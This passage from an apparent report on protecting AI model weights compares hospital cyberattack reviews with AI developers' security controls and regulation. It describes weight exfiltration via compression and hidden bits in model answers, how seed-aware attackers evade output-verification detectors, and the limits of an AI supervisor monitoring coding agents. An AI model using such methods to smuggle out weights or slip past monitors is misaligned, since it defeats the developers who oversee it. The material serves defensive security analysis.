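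These findings come from several independent datasets and fit how attacks are known to work, so they are more believable than any one insurer's ranking. They are still correlations, and an organization's size may partly explain them. In a study of web-hosting companies, size alone explained 71 percent of the variation in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3 percent. WannaCry also tended to hit England's larger hospital trusts.

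Newer figures on patching show how quickly organisations patch, but not how much it helps. Organisations fully fixed 26 percent of the known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, according to the Verizon data in *After Cheap Discovery*. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will let attackers work out how to exploit a flaw very soon after a vendor publishes a patch. If so, a delay that was fairly safe when insurers collected their data may not be safe now, and the older studies probably understate the value of patching quickly.

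The evidence for EDR is thinner but more detailed. Marsh found in 2025 that each additional 25 percent of computers with EDR was associated with a 10 percent lower likelihood of a breach. This gradient is somewhat better evidence than a comparison of companies with and without EDR, although more careful companies probably also cover more computers. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reported that companies that let the software block threats did better than those that used it only to record them. The Irish attack fit the same pattern, as the Department of Health fared better than the HSE. However, NetDiligence warns that attackers increasingly disable EDR early in an attack.

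The 2025 update also found that organisations that regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to suffer a serious incident. Rehearsals may help staff stop an intrusion before it becomes serious, though they can't prevent the intrusion itself. Marsh suggests that they also lead companies to improve other controls.

Woods and Seymour report no result for network segmentation, although the lack of it caused much of the damage at the HSE. They call this kind of gap a searchlight effect, because researchers study what they can measure easily. An outsider can scan the internet for unpatched servers but can't see how a company has divided its internal network, so the missing evidence doesn't mean that segmentation fails. Models can't fill the gap. *Bending the Curve* (2026), for example, applies the mathematics of disease outbreaks to ransomware to help responders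 decide what to do first, but its results depend on the assumed rate of spread.

### Which evidence is strongest

The table ranks the controls by how well researchers have measured them, from best to worst, regardless of the size of the benefit.

| Control | Best evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing training | Randomised trials | Little or no benefit | Counts clicks, not break-ins |
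| MFA | Large study of accounts, including attacks with leaked passwords | About 99% fewer accounts taken over | Smaller benefit for whole companies; Microsoft sells MFA |
| Hardening and fast patching | Several independent sets of claims and network data | Best predictors of fewer incidents | Correlation; studies define them differently |
| EDR | Questionnaires matched with claims | Fewer breaches as coverage rises | One broker's clients |
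| Limits on administrator rights | Questionnaires matched with claims or costs | Fewer claims, somewhat lower costs | Only two studies |
| Rehearsing the response | Questionnaires matched with claims | 13% fewer serious incidents | One broker's clients |
| Segmentation, two-party approval, egress limits | No comparison in these studies | Unknown | Hard to see from outside |

The evidence for MFA is stronger than for patching because Meyer and colleagues observed attackers with the right password failing to get in, which is nearly direct evidence that MFA works. Nobody has published anything as direct for patching, though patching a flaw clearly stops attacks that depend on it. The case for segmentation rests on similar reasoning, but nobody has published a measurement of how often it works in practice.

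#### Criminals looking for easy targets

Nearly all of this evidence concerns criminals who attack many organisations and exploit whichever they can get into. Cyber Essentials is explicitly for common attacks that use readily available tools. Insurance data include only incidents that a client noticed and reported, so if a spy copied a company's files undetected, the data would show no incident there. Woods and Seymour argue that researchers should always measure a control's effect against a particular kind of attacker, and suggest that MFA may have looked weak in Marsh McLennan's data partly because large companies face more capable attackers.

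Comparisons between companies may also overstate how much a control would help against an attacker who wants a particular target. A criminal who meets MFA at one company can move on to another without it. This lowers the first company's risk, so MFA looks effective in the comparison even if the criminal could have got past it with another week's work. An intelligence service that wants one company's files has no reason to switch to another company.

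## Which controls does the evidence support for model weights?

The best-supported controls for model weights are logins that a fake web page cannot capture and alerts that someone has the authority to act on. Limits on outgoing data suit weights better than almost any other secret because the files are so large, but the evidence for these limits comes from arithmetic and laboratory experiments. Support for most other controls comes from what reviewers found after attacks or from reasoning about how a theft would work.

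### Hardware keys and a complete inventory

Most MFA asks for a code or a tap on a phone, and a fake login page can relay either one to the real site. According to RAND, criminals can rent a phishing service that gets around this kind of MFA for about $400 a month. A hardware key is a small device that signs each login request, and its signature works only for the web address that asked for it, so a fake site can't use the signature to log in to the real one.

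MFA has the strongest measured evidence of any control here, with about 99 percent fewer account takeovers in Microsoft's data. But three of the five health intrusions came through a login that MFA did not cover. Security keys on staff accounts achieve little if a contractor's portal still accepts a password, so a developer has to require keys from suppliers too.

Hardware keys protect the login itself. Afterwards the computer stores a token that keeps the user logged in, and an intruder on the same machine can steal it. Anthropic tries to make stolen tokens useless by rejecting sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. Programs are harder to secure because they can't touch a key. They use stored credentials, such as the one contractors misused to reach Anthropic's restricted models.

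A developer also can't protect logins or copies of the weights that it doesn't know about. The HSE had no full list of its equipment or applications, and UnitedHealth could not explain why one portal lacked MFA. A developer needs a list of every copy of its weights. RAND calls it critical to keep all copies on a small number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this. It also recommends searching the network for copies that a developer's researchers have made for their own work. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops.

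Nobody has measured the effect of keeping an inventory. The indirect evidence is fairly good, because the best predictor of fewer incidents is having fewer ways into a company's systems, and a company can only close the ones it has found. An inventory goes out of date quickly because training saves intermediate versions of a model and engineers make compressed ones, which a thief might find almost as useful as the original.

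### Segmentation and approved software

Segmentation would put the servers that hold weights in a part of the network that office computers can't reach directly. The HSE's flat network let intruders spread from one computer to 180 systems, while UnitedHealth kept an attack inside Change Healthcare by cutting its connections. These two cases are the best evidence for segmentation, because no study has measured its effect.

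Segmentation usually fails because somebody opens a connection for convenience and forgets it, as SingHealth's contractor did between the Citrix servers and the patient database. Developers can check for such connections automatically. Anthropic, for example, tests some new infrastructure code to confirm that machines that shouldn't be able to communicate still can't. Shared services are another weak point, as the package store was at OpenAI.

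Allowlisting blocks all software that isn't on an approved list, whereas antivirus software looks for programs known to be bad. Allowlisting would probably have stopped Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike on the first infected computer in Ireland. The closest measured evidence is for hardening in general, not for allowlisting specifically.

Attackers can get around allowlisting by using programs already on the list, such as the system's own administration tools. Allowlisting is also hard to apply to AI research, because researchers write and run new code all day. An approved program that runs Python scripts, for example, will also run malicious ones. Anthropic describes its allowlisting as covering employees' devices, so it is unclear what can run on the servers.

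### Two-party approval and limits on AI agents

Two-party approval requires a colleague to agree to each request for access to the weights, so a stolen account or one dishonest employee is not enough to reach them. It would have made the privileged accounts that intruders took over in Ireland less useful, but nobody has published a measurement of its effect.

Requiring a colleague's approval for access to weights does little if the colleague approves everything. Anthropic has some evidence of this problem from a related kind of approval. Its coding agent usually asks the user before running a command that isn't on a pre-approved list, and the company found this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It attributes this to people no longer paying attention because nearly all commands are harmless. Approval for access to weights should work better if requests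 are rare, which is a reason to keep them rare.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The copy-resistant interfaces that RAND's researchers recommend from SL3 upwards would ease this conflict and seem the better approach.

AI agents need their own limits. A developer can give each agent separate credentials that cover only its task and expire when the task ends, log everything the agent does, and block its access to any system that holds weights. These controls address the same problem of excess privileges that the HSE had, and the best evidence for them is the credential that OpenAI's agents shared.

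Monitoring AI agents is a second line of defence, and Anthropic has published some test results. In early 2026, an AI supervisor checked at least 10 percent of code edits and commands for more than 90 percent of employees. In tests, it caught 91 percent of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks and nearly all of 83 attack records from outside researchers. The tests were small and nobody had refined the examples to evade the supervisor, so a capable agent trying to avoid detection would probably succeed more often. Most Anthropic users also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

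### Keeping weights encrypted while a chip uses them

Encryption normally protects a file in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the file to use it, and an intruder who controls the computer can then read it from memory. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the processor, so someone with full control of the surrounding machine would see only encrypted data. A separate server releases the decryption key only after the chip proves which code it is running, with a signature made using a secret that its manufacturer built in.

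Confidential computing would help against theft by a cloud company's own staff, the threat that Oliver Habryka raised about Anthropic. The healthcare cases include no close match for this threat. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step, but in mid-2024 they considered it not ready for production.

Progress since then has been partial. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from an industry task force, that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. The manufacturers don't promise protection against someone who physically attacks the chip. An attacker might also combine several approved operations in a way that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues say that new security features take chip makers years to develop, so AI developers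 have to ask for them early.

### Egress limits

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains the principle behind egress limits. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. Unlike most security controls, an egress limit doesn't depend on guessing how the thief got in.

A thief could copy a model with 2 terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits, in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, which is too fast for most people to respond. At 10 megabits per second, the same copy would take about 18.5 days, giving a security team plenty of time if it was looking. The intruders in Ireland had 57 days between the first infection and the encryption, long enough to copy the weights three times at the slower speed. A bandwidth cap would have had to be about 3.2 megabits per second to stop them from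 completing even one copy.

The same cap would have helped the HSE less. Copying the reported 700 gigabytes would have taken six and a half days instead of about two.

#### Compression

A thief can shrink the file before sending it. Companies already compress models to reduce running costs, but a thief can compress them further because the copy doesn't have to work immediately and can be repaired later with extra training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from the usual 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. They call this sixteenfold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. After repair, the model scored 54.9 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5 percent for the original.

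The table shows what compression to 1.15 bits per parameter would do to the 2-terabyte example, assuming it starts at 16 bits per parameter.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full file (2 terabytes) | Compressed file (144 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 3 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 32 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 13 days |

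This is close to a worst case. Many developers already run their models at 4 or 8 bits per parameter, and a thief who took that version could not compress it as much further. Brown and colleagues also got worse results with a model of 7 billion parameters, whose score fell from 70.5 to 61.2 percent at a milder compression of 2.26 bits per parameter, although they gave it much less repair training. They suggest that larger models may compress up to 160 times, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals and did not check whether such a model still works. A prudent developer should still base its cap on the size of the compressed file, because compression methods tend to improve.

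Defences against compression have had little success so far. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist it, the compressed file grew by only 3 to 10 percent. They had better results with a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was made, which can help trace a stolen model but does not prevent theft. The watermark survived further training, though they did not test it against someone trying to remove it.

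#### Room for customers

The main objection to egress limits is that they could also restrict the data customers need. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that a cap might let a developer keep serving customers even if an attacker fully controlled its servers. This assumes that ordinary outgoing data is about as large as the weights, which is reasonably likely for a company's most capable model, according to a reply in the comments. RAND's experts were sharply divided, with some calling such limits incredibly useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

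A bandwidth cap of 10 megabits per second allows about 108 gigabytes a day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reports that providers often send and receive hundreds of gigabytes a day. The cap would therefore be too low for many customer-facing systems, but it could suit storage and research clusters that don't serve customers. Those clusters may be the better place to start, since they hold the newest models.

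Compressing replies would allow a tighter cap on the data sent to customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues losslessly shrank chatbot text to about a tenth of its size by using a small model to predict it. They also had a weaker model ask a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions and then write the reply itself. This recovered 23 to 72 percent of the gap between the two models on easier tests, but only 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. On the easier tests, the weaker model did almost as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain there came from the weaker model checking its own work.

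#### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder who controls a server that answers customers could hide pieces of the weights in the model's replies, for example by choosing between two equally natural words to signal a 0 or a 1. Brown and colleagues modelled a thief with 200,000 fake accounts who hides data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. By their formula, stealing a 3.6-terabyte model through ten pages of text per account per day would take more than 16 years. If each account also received one image a day, the theft would take about four months, or under four days with 32-fold compression.

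Their formula also shows how much monitoring matters, though neither detection rate used here comes from data. They assume a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day, which gives the thief an 89 percent chance of finishing the four-month theft. At 5 percent a day, that falls to about one in 400, but the compressed theft would still succeed more than four times in five because it takes so little time.

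Developers can check a model's answers for hidden data by having a trusted server regenerate some of them. Models choose words partly at random, but the random numbers come from a seed, so a second server with the same seed should produce the same words. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues estimated that this kind of check would stretch the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. Identical chips round numbers slightly differently, so answers with no hidden data sometimes fail to match.

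In a follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested four models and found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 percent of honest answers. When they set the 2025 detector to raise an alarm at its first serious mismatch, it did so on nearly all harmless traffic. The detector's designers had not specified how to combine evidence over time, so this result partly reflects the rule they added. Their new method adds up weak evidence across many answers. It caught every attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms.

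Attackers who knew the seed did better. On one model, they hid about 0.03 bits per token (word fragment) and escaped detection through all 250 answers in the test. At that rate, sending out the full 2-terabyte file would take more than 500 trillion tokens, and the compressed file about 38 trillion. But sending out a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or a few thousand words. Egress controls therefore protect weights much better than they protect the keys that decrypt them, so the two should be stored separately.

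### Alerts that somebody can act on

Every slow theft in these calculations succeeds if nobody is watching. The HSE, SingHealth's contractor and OpenAI all had warnings in time to act, but their staff let the activity continue. Staff need to understand the alerts, have a rule for when to escalate them, and have the authority to cut a connection without first finding a senior manager, especially at night and at weekends.

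The measured evidence is modest and concerns EDR. The reviews add the contrast between the HSE and the Irish Department of Health.

The hard part of monitoring is the number of alerts. In early 2026, Anthropic's AI supervisor flagged about 10,000 possible problems a week. Other AI models filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read summaries and about 20 full transcripts. That is a sensible way to handle the load, but a filtering mistake would hide a real attack just as the HSE's unread console did. An egress alarm should be easier to interpret, because there are few innocent reasons for a storage server that normally sends almost nothing to send 100 gigabytes.

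A developer can also make a shutdown less disruptive by running customers' systems separately from its research clusters. Cutting off a research cluster then disrupts a few hours of work, far less than the HSE's shutdown disrupted in Irish hospitals.

### The Irish attack, replayed at an AI developer

The table applies the real dates of the 2021 HSE attack to a hypothetical AI developer with the HSE's weaknesses, whose intruders want its newest model. It shows which controls could have interrupted the attack.

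| Date | In Ireland | At the developer | Controls that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–23 March | An attachment infects a computer, and the intruders add a backdoor | The same happens on a researcher's laptop | Approved software only |
| 31 March | Antivirus software records two hacking tools but doesn't block them | The tools collect passwords from the laptop | Approved software only; a watched alert |
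| 7 May | The intruders use privileged accounts and enter servers | They log in to a research cluster as an administrator | Hardware keys; segmentation; a watched alert |
| By 12 May | They reach seven hospitals through existing connections | They find a copy of the weights on a forgotten server | Segmentation; inventory |
| 12–13 May | They pack files and visit a file-sharing site | They compress the weights and start sending them | Two-party approval; confidential computing; egress limit with an alarm |
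| 14 May | They encrypt the systems | Nothing visible happens | None |

The easiest chance to stop the intruders came on 31 March, 44 days before the attack ended, when somebody could have taken one laptop off the network. Limits on AI agents would matter soon afterwards. If the researcher had an agent running with wide permissions, the intruders could have told it to search for the weights, which might have saved them much of the work they did in May.

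An egress limit would start to slow the intruders only on 12 May. At 10 megabits per second, they would have taken about a tenth of the full file by the early hours of 14 May, or all of a compressed copy. They would also have no reason to stop that night, and could stay and wait for the next model.

The replay overstates how well the controls would work, because real intruders would change their plan when something blocked them. If their passwords were blocked, they might exploit an unpatched flaw like those at Hospitals A and B, so fast patching is needed alongside every control in the table. Still, they would have to get past several controls in a row, and each failed attempt could raise an alert.

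### What strict security costs

Some of these controls take little of researchers' time. Hardware keys take seconds to use, and an inventory is mostly work for the security team. Others change how people do research. In her talk, Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of government secrecy would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies. She also thought US security clearances were too slow for the industry, which employs many people who are not US citizens. RAND's experts argued most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture.

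Staff often get around rules they find too burdensome, leaving managers with less security than they think they have. RAND cites figures that 57 percent of employees write passwords on sticky notes and 62 percent share them by text message or email. English hospitals put off patches to keep clinics running. A researcher who has to wait a day for access to a model has a strong reason to keep a private copy, which would also make the inventory incomplete. The best remedy is to make the approved route quick, for instance with a tool that runs the model on request, and to ask staff which rules they are avoiding.

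Strict security could slow careful companies and let less careful rivals take the lead. This objection has some force because a delay of months matters in this industry, and a company that falls far behind has less influence over how others behave. But a company whose weights are stolen also loses much of its lead. Thiergart adds that rivals have more reason to sabotage one another's models as AI begins to speed up AI research, so a country that had caught up with the leader would still be a threat.

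The objection is much stronger against the most extreme measures than against basics such as hardware keys for contractors, which are unlikely to make a company fall behind. For the expensive measures, Thiergart and colleagues suggest preparing in advance, so that a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This postpones much of the disruption, but the company must still spend money on buildings and chips years earlier. Companies may be reluctant to do that alone. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces will not be enough and proposes a national effort.

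### How strong is the evidence for each control?

"Measurement" in the table means that researchers have compared accounts or organisations with and without the control. "Reviews" means that published reports of real incidents show that lacking the control did harm or that having it helped. "Reasoning" covers arguments, calculations and laboratory tests.

| Control | Failure in the health cases | Support | What it leaves open |
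|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-key MFA on every route | Logins without MFA at SingHealth, Change Healthcare and Advanced | Measurement, for MFA in general | Stolen login tokens; credentials that programs use |
| Watched alerts with authority to act | Ignored or delayed warnings at the HSE and SingHealth | Reviews, plus some measurement of EDR | Too many alerts; careful intruders who set off few |
| Approved software only | Hacking tools that ran freely at the HSE | Reasoning, plus measurement of hardening in general | Misuse of approved programs |
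| Inventory of systems and weight copies | No full list at the HSE | Reviews | New copies that appear every day |
| Segmentation | Flat network at the HSE; needless link at SingHealth | Reviews | Shared services that act as bridges |
| Limits on AI agents' access | Excess privileges at the HSE | Reviews of AI incidents | Agents that evade monitoring |
| Egress limits | Unnoticed copying at the HSE | Reasoning, with laboratory tests | Compression; small secrets; customer traffic |
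| Two-party approval | Stolen privileged accounts at the HSE | Reasoning | Careless approval; two people working together |
| Confidential computing | No close match | Reasoning | Physical attacks; approved code that leaks |

The controls near the bottom of the table have weak evidence mainly because few organisations use them and outsiders can't see them at work, so a developer should not choose controls by grade alone. An egress limit with an alarm is probably more useful to an AI developer than its grade suggests, because a file as large as the model weights would take a long time to copy out under the limit.

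### What attacks by states would further require

Leading intelligence agencies can break many of these controls by attacking the software that enforces them. RAND's researchers write that defending against an attacker with 50 zero-days is quite different from defending against one with two, because an attacker with 50 can get through several layers of software and switch off the monitoring. They cite research in which the median zero-day stayed secret for about five years after its discovery.

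At SL4, RAND therefore recommends moving the critical controls into hardware. A physical device that an intruder can't reprogram from the network would cap outgoing data, and confidential computing would protect the weights while they are in use. The developer would have four independent layers of security instead of the two at SL3. It would also regularly try to steal its own weights and hire people with experience of intelligence agencies. Its security team would have the authority to refuse to give way to other departments, which nobody at the HSE had.

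SL5 includes eight independent security layers and, except for the copies that serve customers, a network with no outside connection. Thiergart and colleagues propose one possible design, in which weights would sit in enclaves, each inside a single building, where only tested and signed code could run. Hardware would cap the data leaving each enclave, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. Two people would have to authorise critical operations, and staff with the most access would undergo the most thorough vetting. Because moving data on disks is slow, this design might rule out training one model across several distant sites.

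The design covers research and internal use, not customers. The draft's isolated network leaves open a question Thiergart raised in 2025, whether a company could keep answering outside requests at all under SL5. The design fits the future the task force expects, in which a company's most valuable models mainly do AI research inside the company.

Thiergart and colleagues list other problems that they can't yet solve. They don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether encrypted links between distant sites could withstand an attack by a state. They have no reliable way to detect malicious material hidden in training data. Their first version also doesn't include measures specifically against AI models that try to copy themselves out. The task force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029.

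Experts disagree about whether this would be enough. Some of those RAND interviewed thought that SL3 measures would stop every kind of attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. There is no public record of a defender stopping an operation by such a state, so the case for the top two levels rests almost entirely on reasoning.

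## Who checks that the lessons are carried out?

The organisation that failed is usually the one that checks whether the lessons are carried out. Auditors and parliaments have followed up some of the healthcare reviews, often years later, and the US and Britain have yet to bring stricter health security rules into force. AI developers have begun to let outsiders inspect their safety work, on terms the developers largely set. The main AI laws cover the security of model weights, but none routinely requires an outsider to test it.

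### What happened after the health reviews

PwC's review of the Irish health service (HSE) contained 83 key recommendations, which the HSE breaks down into 245 parts. The HSE's board accepted them in November 2021, and seven months later the HSE had fully carried out three, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General. That count understates the work, because many of the recommendations take years and some are ongoing. The HSE had moved faster on the faults that let its alerts go unread, arranging round-the-clock network monitoring and installing a device that scanned all traffic entering or leaving the network. It had also won an extra €43 million a year for IT, less than half the annual cost of its seven-year security plan.

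The slower changes are harder to judge. According to ITPro's *The HSE cyber attack was a "landmark event" in Ireland*, the HSE had filled the posts of security chief and technology chief only on an interim basis. Its chief information officer had also been interim before the attack. In May 2025 the audit and risk committee was still urging "a high level of ambition" on cybersecurity, according to Medical Independent (2025). According to HSE (2026), an upbeat account of the organisation's own security conference, its National Cyber Security Programme is entering its second year, so the main programme seems to have started more than three years after PwC reported. In 2025 the HSE was still tendering for better threat detection and incident response, the two things it had most obviously lacked.

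In England, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee examined the WannaCry attack within a year. By then NHS Digital had inspected 200 trusts, and every one had failed, some of them narrowly. The National Audit Office (2025) later examined the whole of government. The government had funded national cybersecurity programmes worth £650 million from 2011 and £1.9 billion from 2016, but independent assessors had checked 58 critical government systems and found significant gaps in them. In January 2026 a minister told Parliament that "we must do far more" and announced a central cyber unit and more than £210 million (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 6th January 2026*, 2026).

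The worst attacks on English hospitals since WannaCry have come through suppliers such as Advanced and Synnovis, instead of through unpatched hospital computers. Synnovis runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London. Ransomware struck it in June 2024, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. Both attacks show that a hospital gains little from following the advice on patching if a supplier doesn't, but they aren't evidence that the NHS ignored that advice.

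Singapore acted fastest. The government accepted all 16 of the inquiry's recommendations when it published the report, and the data protection regulator fined IHiS S$750,000 and SingHealth S$250,000 the same month. In November 2023 attackers flooded the public health network with traffic and cut off hospitals' internet services for about seven hours. The network's operator found no sign that they had reached patient data. That is mildly encouraging, but one attack of a different kind, using a different weakness, is a weak test of the reforms.

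After a breach at Manage My Health, an online service for patients, New Zealand officials planned to release the review together with the ministry's plan for carrying out its recommendations, according to the Ministry of Health's *Public release of ‘Manage My Health’ cyber security breach review* (2026). Outsiders can then check progress against a published list, whereas the Irish auditor had to ask the HSE to produce one.

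### Health security rules that have stalled

American health organisations must follow the Security Rule, which the US health department (HHS) issued under a 1996 law, HIPAA. In December 2024, ten months after the attack on Change Healthcare, HHS proposed a stricter version. According to the law firm Hunton, it would require multi-factor authentication, encryption and network segmentation, with limited exceptions for the first two.

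HHS had planned to take final action on the rule by May 2026. It now lists the rule as a "long-term action" with a target of July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). In December 2025, more than 100 health organisations asked the health secretary to withdraw the proposal, citing the burden of complying, according to Troutman (2026), another law firm.

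Some objections concern the drafting. In *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), the EHR Association, a trade body for makers of health record software, objects that the proposal would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The association wants the rule to cite an existing set of voluntary health security practices, but the programme behind them has published nothing new since 2024. The association has also called for a second proposal, which could delay the rule further.

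The existing rule still applies in the meantime, and HHS mostly enforces it after something has gone wrong. In June 2026, for example, HHS settled a ransomware investigation with the employee health plans of Spencer Gifts, a retailer. Such a settlement can force one organisation to improve, but only after intruders have found the weakness.

Britain is further along with its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would amend 2018 regulations on the networks behind essential services and extend them to large data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would therefore cover the kind of supplier that hospitals cannot inspect. The bill passed the Commons and was due to enter its committee stage in the Lords on 1 September 2026. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) expected it to become law late in 2026 but to have little practical effect until around 2028, about six years after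 the attack on Advanced, because the details depend on later regulations.

### What the law requires of AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to deal directly with the security of frontier model weights. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or alteration by insiders or outsiders.

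The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could in principle comply with security that stops only amateurs, provided it described that security honestly. It may redact its published framework to protect trade secrets or its own cybersecurity, but it must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. This rule would have allowed Anthropic's disputed change of May 2025 but required the company to justify it publicly.

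Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovered a theft would have no duty under that provision to report it until someone was hurt or killed, when a report could not help much. American hospitals, by contrast, have to report a breach of patient data even if nobody has yet misused it.

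The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Companies must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require them to use any. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed this before passing the bill.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, has many similar requirements. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both state laws face some federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

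The European Union's AI Act is stricter on paper. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can enforce this duty and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A code of practice spells out what "adequate" means. Companies don't have to sign it, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories choose a security goal that covers at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. They also promise to keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, and to have a team watch for alerts from EDR or similar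 software. The HSE lacked both kinds of control in 2021. If weights leave without permission, a signatory must make its first report within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

Even this code leaves much of the checking to the developer. It calls for independent security reviews when a company's own experts can't confirm that it meets its goal, but the company is the first to judge whether they can. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, which gives Europe the strongest outside check of the three.

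| Rule | Duty on weights | Must a developer report a theft? | Enforcement | Outside test of security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework | Only if it causes death or injury | Attorney general; up to $1 million a violation | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar framework | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not required |
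| EU AI Act and code | Adequate protection; the code adds specific controls | Yes, within five days under the code | European Commission; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | If in-house expertise falls short, or if the Commission steps in |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a two-page agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. A company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

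This structure would have helped the HSE, whose board received a list of weaknesses but had no one to explain their consequences or insist on repairs. But the accord mainly concerns how models behave. Its controls cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and companies promise that their models will not hack into systems in unintended ways. In Mascellino's account, none of the four layers includes protecting weights from theft.

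The accord originally had no dates. After a meeting on 3 December the companies accepted five, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

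Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies must also hire them a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may start before they have a settled standard to audit against, and the one they receive will be the company's own. England's inspectors could test every trust against the same standard, and so could establish that all of them had failed.

Nobody can enforce the accord. Trump called it morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord still has some value, because the six companies include Meta, which refused to sign the European code, and because it is easier to hold a company to a public promise with a date than to a general intention. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact,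 back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he didn't name members or describe its powers.

A separate federal programme may do more to protect weights, though only for a few weeks per model. A June 2026 executive order provides for early government access to frontier models, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to consider allowing up to 30 days for this before a release. The government has not published its testing framework, but Fortune reported in August that submitted models would stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed access logs and limits on the company's own employees. If that is accurate, the government is asking for stricter custody during the review than any American law requires at other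 times.

### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given access similar to an employee's to six people from METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

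OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These arrangements go well beyond a single visit after an incident. Someone who works inside a company for months can notice a control that exists only on paper, such as the filters that Anthropic's contractors never passed through. But METR has less authority than a bank examiner, who works for a regulator that can demand documents and punish the bank. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and either of them can end the arrangement.

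The four organisations are also better placed to judge AI models than network security. They specialise in testing how AI systems behave or studying what happens inside them, whereas a company that wanted to know whether a spy could copy its weights would hire penetration testers. The security reviews that reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 remain unpublished, and Anthropic objects that RAND had no access to its internal systems. Giving one qualified assessor that access, with permission to publish only the security level, would settle much of the dispute without showing attackers where the gaps are.

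### How AI reviews compare with health reviews

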